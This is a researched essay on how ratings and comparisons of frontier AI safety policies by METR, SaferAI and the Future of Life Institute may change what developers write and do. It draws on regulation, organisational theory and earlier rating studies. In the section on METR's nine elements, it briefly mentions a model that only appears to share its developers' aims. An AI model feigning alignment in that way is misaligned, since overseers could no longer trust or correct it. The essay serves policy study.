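# How comparisons and ratings of frontier AI safety policies shape what developers write and do

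## Frontier safety policies and the organisations that compare them

A frontier AI safety policy is a document in which a company sets out how it will test its frontier AI models for severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and what it will do if the tests find one. Frontier models are the most capable models of the day. Anthropic calls its document a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. By December 2025, twelve companies had published such a policy.

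Frontier AI developers write their own safety policies, and when the first ones were published, no law specified what they had to contain. Several outside organisations have since begun to compare the policies. Some record what each policy contains, while others score or grade them. These comparisons may affect what developers write, and perhaps how they handle their models.

### One threshold, from test to decision

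*Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) divides a safety policy into two parts. The company first names the capabilities, usually called capability thresholds, that would make a model too dangerous to develop or release without extra protection. It then promises to add that protection when a model reaches a threshold, or to stop if the protection proves inadequate.

The second version of OpenAI's policy, for example, sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, High and Critical. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reproduces the wording in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A model reaches High if it can give novices, meaning people with basic relevant technical training, meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what they could have managed with the tools of 2021.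 It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention once someone connects it to the right equipment.

When OpenAI tests a new model, its staff try to draw out everything it can do, because a less thorough test could miss a dangerous skill. To assess Claude 3.7 Sonnet's biological capabilities, Anthropic measured how much it helped novices, tested it on tasks involved in acquiring a pathogen, and gave it a public set of biology questions. Test results can fall close to a risk threshold. OpenAI judged that its research tool, deep research, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices before the company added safeguards.

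If OpenAI concludes that the model has reached High, its policy rules out release until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. These safeguards might be filters on prompts and answers, or monitoring of how people use the model. The policy also calls for security controls during development to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. At Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

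At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough and approves the descriptions of possible harm behind each threshold, but the company's leadership can override it. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of company grades from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risks, recommends ending that power. It also finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. Much also depends on how readers interpret single words. Pistillo relays the complaint that observers could reasonably disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" meant in OpenAI's first policy. The second version still relies on the word "meaningful".

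*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends a stricter kind of threshold, which pairs a measurement of danger with a measurement of protection. OpenAI's High threshold has no figures for either. To use invented numbers, if novices using a model get half of a set of laboratory planning tasks right, the policy might require filters that stop 99 in 100 harmful requests. A company that cannot reach the second figure should pause until it can.

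That last step, a promise to stop developing or deploying a model if the required safeguards are not ready, is a pause commitment. Meta's policy, as METR quoted it in December 2025, committed the company to stop development if a model reached the policy's critical threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk.

### From a voluntary idea to a legal duty

METR introduced the concept of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December. In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories promised to assess the risks of their models, define thresholds at which those risks would be unacceptable unless mitigated, apply the mitigations, and publish a framework describing all this. Their deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

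Twelve companies had published policies by the end of that year: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, lists six signatories that had not, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework at Mistral or at Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai. It also found none at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

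The European Union was the first to legislate. On 10 July 2025 the European Commission released its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes in detail. The Code shows developers how to meet duties under the EU's AI Act that took effect on 2 August 2025. Its safety chapter covers models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Signing is voluntary, but companies have a strong reason to sign because regulators presume that a company that follows the Code complies with the Act. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral voiced support, while Meta said it would not sign.

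Signatories must write a safety and security framework and send it to the EU's AI Office. They are required to publish only a summary, and only under limited conditions, so a company could have a framework that outside reviewers never see.

California went further on publication with SB 53, a law in force since 1 January 2026 that requires large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to write, publish and comply with a framework. A company that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

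New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that are not yet in force. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Late changes brought the act closer to California's law. Legislators adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

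SB 315, which the governor of Illinois signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some provisions start on 1 January 2028. DLA Piper (2026) gives the later date only for the audit provisions, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also gives it for the duty to have a framework.

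In early December 2026, the AI Act's duties and SB 53 are in force, and the other two state laws take effect within weeks. A federal law does not look close. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that consensus was hard to reach and that President Trump still opposed regulation. Davis Wright Tremaine argue that the three state laws are similar enough to be a national standard in practice, since developers deploy the same models everywhere.

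### Who does the comparing

Stelling and colleagues, working at the non-profit SaferAI, sort earlier comparisons into descriptive reviews, which record what policies contain without grading them, and ratings, which give each company a score or grade. METR, the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the developers set up, have all published descriptive reviews. The table lists the main organisations that compare policies, with two newcomers from 2026 at the bottom.

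| Comparer | Who runs and supports it | What it examines | Describes or grades | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Research non-profit; AI companies have given it model access and tokens (usage credits) | Published safety policies | Describes: notes which of nine common elements each policy has | Active; latest comparison December 2025 |
| SaferAI | Research non-profit | Published safety policies | Grades: percentage score on 65 criteria | Active; ratings updated July 2026 |
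| Future of Life Institute | Non-profit | Public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a company survey | Grades: A to F, from a panel of seven experts | Active; fourth edition July 2026 |
| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman, alone and without funding at launch | Public information on what companies do | Grades: percentage scores | Unmaintained since September 2025 |
| FAR.AI | Research organisation | Models' safeguards, by attacking them | Ranks | New, July 2026 |
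| Artificial Analysis | Benchmarking company | Models' refusals of harmful requests | Scores | New, 1 December 2026 |

The organisations differ in how much they want to influence developers. SaferAI's stated objective, reproduced in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*, is to make frontier AI safer through better risk management and to hold companies more accountable. METR says its index is not an endorsement of the documents in it, and hopes that gathering them will enable "more dialogue, comparison, and critique".

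METR also works closely with the companies whose policies it describes. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and acknowledges that these companies supplied the access and tokens it uses in its research. This gives METR knowledge that a reader of public documents lacks. It also makes METR less distant from the developers than Stein-Perlman, working alone, could be.

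A Future of Life Institute grade mostly reflects things other than a company's safety policy, which accounts for one of six domains and four of 37 indicators. The other domains cover matters such as whistleblower protection, benchmark performance and military work. For the policy domain, the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on SaferAI's evidence, although the institute's own panel sets the grades. Low marks from both organisations for the same policy are therefore not fully independent findings.

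Stein-Perlman's scorecard covered companies' actions more broadly, including how well they were preparing to prevent catastrophic misuse and protect their model weights. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining it in September 2025, so it doesn't cover changes developers made in 2026.

The two newcomers test models instead of comparing policies. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four leading models by how much it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Alongside the ranking, FAR.AI published a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

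Reviewers have trouble keeping up with revisions to the policies. METR's December 2025 comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic released version 3.0 in February 2026, and by November METR had version 3.4 in its index.

### Three questions about the effect of comparison

Comparison could act as a normalising force that pushes organisations to adopt the same structure or practices, whether or not these work better. For example, a developer might add a section on oversight because a reviewer's table has a row for it. The section is useful if it leads someone to catch a dangerous release, but if nobody inside the company consults it, it only makes the policy look more like those of other developers.

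It is not necessarily bad for safety policies to become more alike. In January 2025, Pistillo complained that they differed too much for outsiders to compare them, and wanted standards bodies to define a common set of capabilities to watch for. Stelling and colleagues expect comparisons to make it harder for companies to call a measure impractical once a rival has committed to it. They also think a public score may push companies to improve where reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. These are predictions about how developers will react, and testing them requires separating three questions.

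Comparing the same developers' policies at two or more dates would show whether they have become more alike. Shared headings are weak evidence, because two companies can both have a section on thresholds and mean quite different things by the term. Pistillo's complaint provides a rough starting point in early 2025, when the differences were still large.

Developers may have changed their policies because of earlier commitments or regulation rather than comparisons. The Seoul signatories had all promised thresholds and mitigations before most of them published a policy. The Code of Practice asks for measurable risk tiers defined by what a model can do, and SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they define and assess their thresholds. A company that added thresholds in late 2025 therefore had enough reason to do so even if nobody had compared its policy with another. A change would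 be stronger evidence that comparisons had an effect if it answered a particular criticism, came soon after it, and met no legal requirement. A statement from the company about why it made the change would also help, though companies have their own reasons for giving or withholding credit.

Policies alone cannot show whether safety has improved. A developer can raise its score by writing down what it already does, and it may also do careful work that it never publishes. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. Better evidence would come from attacking the safeguards to test them, or from records of what a company did when a model crossed a threshold. Longer policies may not contain firmer promises. The institute's July 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published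 fuller frameworks, but that all four had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause.

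## Why being compared might change a policy: theory and evidence from older ratings

Safety policies are so new that there are only a few rounds of comparison to study. Theories of how organisations respond to outside judgement are decades older, and researchers have had much longer to observe how ratings affect law schools, polluters and listed companies.

### Why organisations in one field grow alike

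DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, a reprint of their 1983 article, argue that once a set of organisations has become a field, managers who try to change their own organisation for rational reasons end up making it more like the others. They call this isomorphism and distinguish coercive, mimetic and normative forms.

Coercive isomorphism comes from bodies that an organisation depends on, such as regulators and funders, and from firmly established expectations about proper behaviour. Mimetic isomorphism occurs when managers who don't know the right answer copy what their peers have done. In normative isomorphism, experts develop recommended practices and spread them through professional channels.

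An AI developer could feel all of these pressures at once. It might add a section on thresholds because SB 53 requires one, copy the layout of Anthropic's policy because nobody has settled what a good policy looks like, and hire risk specialists who share a view of what a competent policy contains. DiMaggio and Powell offer hypotheses about how ambiguous goals and uncertain technology affect the process, and both are common in AI safety. Developers have no record of past catastrophes to check a threshold against, so another company's threshold may be the best guide they have.

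Sharkey and Bromley (2015), in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, apply these ideas to ratings. A rating draws attention to an issue and helps define which behaviour counts as acceptable. It gives companies something new to compete over and shows laggards whom to copy. Sharkey and Bromley expect the pressure on a company to grow as more of its peers are rated, partly because customers and investors who want to avoid a poorly rated company then have more alternatives. Even an unrated company may respond, either because it belongs to the same industry associations as rated companies or because its managers expect it to be rated later.

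Safety policies could grow more similar without any of these pressures, because developers who face the same technical problem might reach the same answer independently.

### Adopting a structure and keeping it away from the work

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explain why an organisation might adopt a formal structure that does little for its daily work. Societies develop shared beliefs, which Meyer and Rowan call myths, about what a proper organisation looks like. An organisation that builds these myths into its structure gains legitimacy and resources, and is more likely to survive. When the structure fits badly with the work, organisations decouple the two, and people trust that the work is sound instead of inspecting it.

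In an AI company, decoupling might mean that a safety committee with an impressive charter meets only after the product team has set the launch date. This can happen even if the people who wrote the charter believe in it and the product team is just following its usual schedule. An outside reviewer who reads only the charter would see a sound procedure.

SB 53 may weaken decoupling, because a large developer that departs from its own framework now risks a fine. That risk also gives the company's lawyers a reason to replace firm promises with discretionary language that is harder to violate, so a policy could match practice more closely because it promises less.

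### What law schools did about their rankings

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder developed the idea of reactivity in a 2007 article on the *U.S. News and World Report* rankings of American law schools. Reactivity is a change in behaviour caused by measuring that behaviour. Their work, which Sharkey and Bromley summarise, draws on interviews with law school administrators, employers and alumni.

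Law schools at first denounced the rankings, but prospective students and employers found them useful for comparing the quality of legal education. Administrators feared losing the support of both groups, and they turned to activities that would raise their school's rank even where the benefit to students was less clear.

The law schools changed because people they depended on were using the magazine's rankings, not because they had come to agree with the magazine. AI safety ratings may lack such an audience. A company that buys access to a model for programming will look at price and performance, and perhaps never at SaferAI's percentages. More likely audiences are regulators, journalists and researchers deciding where to work. If those groups pay little attention to a safety rating, the law school findings are a poor guide to its effects.

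### How effort moves to the measured task

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) raise a similar worry in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, which models an employer who pays a worker to do several things, some of which are hard to measure. One of their examples is the debate over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drill the basic skills that appear in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

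In the model, the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task. The employer sees only imprecise signals of that effort and ties pay to them, so the worker weighs the expected pay against the cost of the effort and the risk of an unlucky measurement. Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly assume that the cost depends on total effort, however the worker divides it. A higher reward for one task therefore draws effort away from the others. Rewarding a task becomes less worthwhile as the competing tasks become harder to measure, and in some cases the employer does best to pay a flat wage.

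An invented example shows how this could apply to a safety policy. Suppose a developer has 100 staff-days to divide between the text of its policy, which a rating would score, and its safeguards, which the rating would not cover. The quality of each grows with the square root of the days spent on it, so four times as many days produce twice the quality. Before any rating exists, the developer values a unit of safeguard quality at 2, because safeguards prevent expensive incidents, and a unit of text quality at 1.

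The company does best when one more day would bring the same benefit on either task. With *p* days on policy text and *s* days on safeguards, this happens when 1/√*p* = 2/√*s*. Since *p* + *s* = 100, the company spends 20 days on text and 80 on safeguards.

A rating then doubles the value of good text from 1 to 2. This makes the two tasks equally rewarding, so the company splits its time evenly between them. The quality of the text rises by 58% and that of the safeguards falls by 21%, but anyone who judged the company by its documents would think it had become safer.

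An audit that also scores safeguards can reverse the shift. If it raises the value of good safeguards from 2 to 4, the company goes back to spending 20 days on text and 80 on safeguards. If it raises that value only to 3, perhaps because the auditors can see only some of the safeguards, the company moves about 19 of the 30 lost days back to safeguards.

| Situation | Value of text quality | Value of safeguard quality | Days on text | Days on safeguards |
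|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rating | 1 | 2 | 20 | 80 |
| Rating of text only | 2 | 2 | 50 | 50 |
| Rating of text, partial audit of safeguards | 2 | 3 | 31 | 69 |
| Rating of text, full audit of safeguards | 2 | 4 | 20 | 80 |

The harm in this example depends on assuming that total effort is fixed. If the rating of text also led the company to raise its total from 100 to 160 days, an even split would leave 80 days for safeguards, as many as before. With any larger increase, safeguards would get more days than before, even though the rating did not measure them.

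Writing the policy and building safeguards may also compete less for effort than in the example. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should group easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, so that rewards for the first job don't draw effort away from the second. Many developers presumably do something like this already, with policy staff writing the document and engineers building the filters, though both tasks would still compete for executives' limited attention. And some criteria can't be met by writing alone, since a company that promises a specific test before each release has to run the test or break its promise.

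In the model, the employer designs all of the worker's rewards and can offer a flat wage, as Holmstrom and Milgrom sometimes recommend. Nobody has that control over an AI developer's rewards. METR, SaferAI, customers and regulators each reward different things, and none of them can offer a flat wage.

### Pollution after a poor rating

Ratings can change what companies do as well as what they write, according to evidence from companies that release toxic chemicals. The ratings came from KLD Research and Analytics, which assessed companies for investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible businesses. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) expected companies with poor ratings to respond most strongly, especially where improvement was cheap or likely to bring a larger benefit.

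KLD's decision to rate more companies let them test this by comparing newly rated companies with similar ones that still had no rating. By Sharkey and Bromley's account, newly rated companies with a poor evaluation tended to cut their emissions more than either their unrated peers or the companies that KLD had judged more favourably.

The result is persuasive because it compares rated companies with unrated ones. New regulation or cheaper technology could also have reduced emissions, but either would have affected unrated companies too. Some doubt remains, because companies that pollute heavily have more room to improve and may face other pressures at the same time.

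Sharkey and Bromley used the KLD ratings again to ask whether a company also responds to its peers' ratings. They tracked annual emissions, in pounds, at companies that KLD began rating between 2001 and 2004 and at others that stayed unrated. Emissions were often lower when a larger share of a company's peers was rated. The strength of this relationship depended on whether the company was itself rated, whether its rating was good or bad, and often on regulation and competition in its industry.

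Chicago Booth's *One way to tame polluters*, a summary of the research, reports that companies responded to being rated whatever rating they received. That does not fit well with Chatterji and Toffel's emphasis on poor ratings. Both studies rely on the same rating agency, so the later one usefully extends the earlier one but does not independently replicate it. Together they support the claim that ratings can affect physical behaviour, but it is less certain whether the effect requires a bad score.

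Companies could often cut pollution quickly and cheaply. Sharkey and Bromley list examples from official reports: an electronics firm replaced a solder bath every 24 months instead of every 18, and a chemicals firm had its supervisors look for leaks every four hours. For an AI developer, the cheapest quick response to a bad score is probably to add a paragraph to its safety policy, since better protection of model weights takes longer and costs more. From Chatterji and Toffel's reasoning about low-cost opportunities, we would therefore expect developers to add many such paragraphs.

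The pollution studies also measured an outcome separate from the rating, since pounds of emissions can rise or fall whatever rating KLD gives a company. A study that measures success by a policy's score has no such outside check, because a company can raise the score by changing the text that the rater reads.

*How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2007) looked separately at the "concerns" and "strengths" that KLD recorded for each company. Concerns summarised past environmental performance fairly well, and companies with more of them later had slightly more pollution and more violations. Environmental strengths did not accurately predict pollution or violations. If the same holds for AI developers, a rater's list of what is missing from a company's policy could be more informative than the rater's praise.

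### Why sustainability raters disagree

Companies that want to please their raters have a problem if the raters disagree. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, studied six agencies, including KLD, that rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. An earlier version covered five agencies, and MIT Sloan gives the average correlation between their ratings as 0.61, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Credit ratings from different agencies agree far more closely.

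Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' indicators into a common set of categories, which let them separate three sources of disagreement. Agencies differ in scope when, for example, one counts lobbying and another doesn't. They differ in measurement when they use different indicators to judge the same thing, such as labour practices. They differ in weight when they count the same category more or less heavily in the total. Measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

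Changing the weights would therefore have done little to reconcile the agencies' ratings. Most of the disagreement was about how well a company was doing on a matter that both agencies assessed. AI safety raters also disagree, and they can do so in a similar way. For example, two reviewers can differ on whether "we will pause where appropriate" is a commitment to pause.

The research also found a rater effect, meaning that an agency's overall view of a company influenced the marks it gave that company in specific categories. An AI company with a good reputation might similarly get more credit for a vague sentence than a rival would for the same words. Raters can guard against this by scoring passages without knowing which company wrote them, although policies are distinctive enough that an expert might guess.

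Disagreement among raters weakens the pressure towards one standard structure, because a developer can't satisfy every rater and can publicise its most favourable score. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) nevertheless argue against a single method for ESG ratings. They say standardisation would fix an imperfect measure in place, leave companies free to manipulate it and remove the incentive to develop a better one. They also say that the existing ratings, despite their disagreement, contain a real signal, particularly about stock returns.

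### Stanford's transparency index

The closest AI parallel is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, so the index covers many of the same developers. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about what it discloses, from the sources of its training data to its protection of whistleblowers. The index rates openness rather than safety, but it has scored several developers repeatedly, and its editors have recorded how companies reacted. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the third edition and looks back on the earlier two.

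| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers collected public information, and companies could contest their scores |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports, which could contain new disclosures |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; the researchers compiled the other six |

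Much of the rise from 37 to 58 in seven months came from a change in method, so it is weaker evidence that a poor score prompts improvement than it first appears. The 2024 edition let companies publish information in the reports they prepared for the index, and on average they disclosed something new on 16.6 of the 100 questions. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, the new information accounted for about half of their points. Some companies gained points by clarifying that they did not use human labour to create training data.

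These were real disclosures, and Wan and colleagues say that some companies developed internal transparency processes for the index, which is a change inside the organisation. This is also what reactivity would look like, since companies gave the answers because they were asked the questions. Their underlying conduct might have been the same in both years.

The fall to an average of 41 should be read with equal care. Of the researchers' 100 questions for 2025, 55 were new, 36 were revised and only nine were unchanged. Some of the revised questions were deliberately stricter. A company could previously earn a point by describing a model's capabilities in broad terms, such as "text generation", but now it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. The group of companies also changed, and xAI, a newcomer, scored only 14.

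Some of the decline occurred because companies stopped disclosing information they had once published, rather than because of the new questions. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions involved in training its model in 2024, but not in 2025. Among companies that appeared in both editions, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2.

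Companies also became less willing to take part. The researchers contacted 23 companies for the third edition, and seven agreed to submit a report, half as many as the year before. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another did not regard itself as an AI developer. Failing to cooperate did not always lead to a large drop in score. Anthropic submitted no report and lost 5 points, while Meta submitted one and lost 29.

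A company's score partly reflects how much effort it puts into the rating process. After the researchers sent out initial scores, companies corrected or added to their answers on an average of 18.9 questions and gained almost 10 points. Companies that prepared their own reports also scored considerably higher than the rest. A similar exchange with a safety rater could raise a developer's score within weeks without any change to its models.

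The index appears to have led companies to disclose some information relevant to severe risks. Eight of the 13 companies now describe how they protect their model weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of these disclosures. An earlier study had found that 11 of 16 companies that made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration had published nothing on the subject by the end of 2024. These descriptions are somewhat useful to outsiders, but they don't show that the security measures would prevent a theft.

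Eight companies disclosed which safety measures they had added after a model's initial training, but only three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published evaluations of how well such measures worked. No company gave outsiders what they would need to repeat those evaluations.

Companies still differ widely in transparency after three editions of the index. Scores ranged from 12 to 54 in 2023 and from 14 to 95 in 2025. Wan and colleagues attribute the spread mainly to how much each company prioritizes transparency. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum that they scored (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) were all in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but see little reward for a very high one. If so, a rating might raise the weakest policies to an acceptable level without improving the best ones.

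The 2023 index also influenced the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act. A rating can therefore affect even companies that ignore it, because legislators can turn its questions into legal duties. A researcher who credited later disclosures entirely to the law would miss the rating's part in them.

### Predictions for safety policies

If comparison pushes developers towards a shared norm, their safety policies should become more alike in structure with each version. Among features that no law or earlier commitment requires, those that reviewers look for should spread faster than the rest. The range of transparency scores has widened, however, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that comparison has this effect.

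If ratings change policies, developers with low scores should improve most, mainly on the items that raters score. But low scorers also have more room to rise and may be newer to writing policies, so a rise in their total score is weak evidence that the ratings caused it. A better test is whether the scored parts of a company's policy improved faster than comparable unscored parts of the same policy. Chatterji and Toffel's argument also implies that the items that take the fewest resources to improve should change first.

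Being compared should change a policy's wording more than it changes what the company does. Decoupling predicts this because the company wants legitimacy, and the effort model predicts it because the company has limited time. Attacking an AI model's safeguards before and after the company revises its policy would test this prediction. If the safeguards improve as fast as the wording, both theories are incomplete, perhaps because writing a promise down makes staff carry it out.

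Developers can be expected to neglect work that raters leave out, at least when it competes with scored work for the same people. This neglect is hard to observe because outsiders tend to know least about what nobody measures. It may be easier to detect when raters revise their criteria. If developers stop publishing information soon after a rater stops asking for it, the rating was probably why they had kept publishing it.

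Finally, a developer that withdraws a commitment after it has become normal should face consequences, such as a lower grade, public criticism, the departure of staff or trouble with regulators. A company that expected them would probably explain its decision at length. Under the theory of isomorphism, however, companies that imitate one another under uncertainty can also imitate a retreat, and each withdrawal reduces the consequences of the next. In a mild example from the transparency index, AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its computing and energy figures and still finished third.

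## METR's comparison of what the policies contain

METR published four editions of its *Common Elements* comparison between August 2024 and December 2025, each recording what safety policies contained at the time.

### From three policies to twelve

METR published the first edition on 29 August 2024, three months after the Seoul summit. It compared the three detailed policies that existed at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and identified eight themes that all three shared, illustrating each with excerpts. A footnote mentioned one more policy, from the coding start-up Magic, but METR did not use it to draw up the list.

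The November 2024 edition kept the same three companies and eight themes. It quoted Anthropic's October 2024 policy instead of the earlier one, and METR expressed more concern about biological risk. In August, METR had written that language models were not substantially more helpful with a biological weapon than a search engine. In November, it dropped that statement and reported that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini had reached the company's "medium" risk level because they could help experts plan known biological threats.

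By March 2025 there were twelve policies. METR checked whether the nine additional policies had the components it had already found in the first three, and presented the results in a table. It also replaced "covered threat models" with "capability thresholds" in its list and split the item on halting development and deployment into two, which brought the total to nine components.

The latest edition, which METR dates to 9 December 2025, covers the same twelve companies and nine elements. It quotes revised policies where companies had updated them, and adds the matching passages from the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53.

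METR built the list from the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so those three were bound to do well on it. The list could not include anything shared only by the other nine companies' policies. The results therefore measure how closely later policies resemble three early ones, which is narrower than measuring how much all twelve have in common.

### The nine elements and their counts

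| Element | What METR looks for | March 2025 | December 2025 | Companies without it in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | The policy describes capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards. | 9 | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Model weight security | The company plans to keep unauthorised people away from the model's weights. | 11 | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment mitigations | The company limits misuse of its models, for example by training them to refuse or by monitoring their output. | 11 | 12 | None |
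| Halting deployment | The company will not deploy a dangerous model until its safeguards are adequate. | 8 | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Halting development | The company will stop developing such a model until its safeguards are adequate. | 7 | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Capability elicitation | The company tests in a way that brings out everything the model can do. | 7 | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
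| Evaluation timing | The policy states when and how often the company will test. | 9 | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | The policy provides for oversight of its own execution, inside or outside the company. | 10 | 12 | None |
| Updating | The company intends to revise the policy over time. | 12 | 12 | None |

Some of these elements depend on others. METR points out that filters and monitoring work only while the developer controls the weights, so a company with poor security could lose both protections if its weights were stolen. METR treats halting development separately from halting deployment because a model can be dangerous before release. Someone might steal it, and developers can detect and correct some problems only during training, such as a model that merely appears to share its developers' aims. Capability elicitation matters because a model trained to refuse harmful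 requests may still have the harmful skill, which a user could later reach with a clever prompt.

METR's comparison checks twelve policies for nine elements, which makes 108 possible entries. In December 2025, 89 of the 108 (82%) were present. Without the three policies that supplied the list of elements, the figure is 62 of 81 (77%).

Six companies had all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. Amazon had eight, Magic seven and xAI six. NVIDIA and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each had five. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, had four.

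These percentages depend partly on how finely METR divides the policies. All but Cohere promised at least one kind of halt, but only six companies promised both. If METR had treated halting as a single item and accepted either promise, the overall figure would be 83 out of 96, or 86%. If it had required both, the figure would be 81%.

In March the total was 84, or 78%. Most of the increase by December probably came from how METR read the policies rather than from what the companies wrote, so it is weak evidence that the policies became more alike. Seven entries changed between the two editions. Three of them belong to xAI, which had replaced a draft with a finished policy. It gained entries for halting deployment and accountability, and lost the one for evaluation timing. Cohere gained an entry for deployment mitigations, Meta gained one for evaluation timing, and NVIDIA gained entries for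 accountability and halting development.

Cohere, Meta and NVIDIA do not seem to have revised their policies between March and December. In early December 2025, METR's index showed updates for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but not for these three. The December comparison also quotes Meta describing its document as a first iteration, and Cohere describing its own as a first published version. If the texts were unchanged, METR found elements in December that it had not credited in March. Four of the five points by which the total rose would then come from METR's rereading of the same texts, and one from xAI's new policy.

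A strict reader and a generous one could therefore differ by several entries on the same documents. The count also can't show whether six of the companies' policies are still becoming more similar, because those companies already had the highest possible count in December.

### Different promises under the same heading

A company gets an entry whether its promise is firm or loose. The table below pairs passages that METR quotes under the same element.

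| Element | More specific wording | Looser wording |
|---|---|---|
| Halting development | G42: "further capabilities development of the model must be paused" | NVIDIA: "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" |
| Model weight security | G42, at its highest level: "strong enough to resist concerted attempts with support from state programs" | Meta, at its highest level: "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable" |
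| Accountability | Anthropic: "we will commission a third-party review" | xAI: "designating risk owners" |
| Updating | Microsoft: "Every six months, we will have an explicit discussion" | Naver: "continuously updated to keep up with changing environments" |

G42 promises to pause if it fails to reach the required level of security. NVIDIA promises to pause when necessary, but leaves that judgment to someone unspecified, presumably at the company. An outsider could in principle tell if G42 broke its promise, but would struggle to say what would count as NVIDIA breaking its own. Stelling and colleagues make the same complaint about vague commitments across these twelve policies.

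xAI's accountability passage goes on to list four things it might do on learning of an imminent and significantly harmful event, including notifying law enforcement and shutting a system down. Each one comes with the word "may", so xAI could do none of them and still be following its policy.

METR lists Google DeepMind under both kinds of halt and supports both entries with the same passage, which gives examples of when the company would consider a model's risk acceptable. In one example, security has reached the recommended level, but the company can also proceed if it "otherwise" judges its security adequate. Readers can infer that Google DeepMind would hold back a model whose risk it found unacceptable, though this is weaker than G42's explicit pause. METR notes in a footnote that there is no consensus on how to determine an acceptable level of risk.

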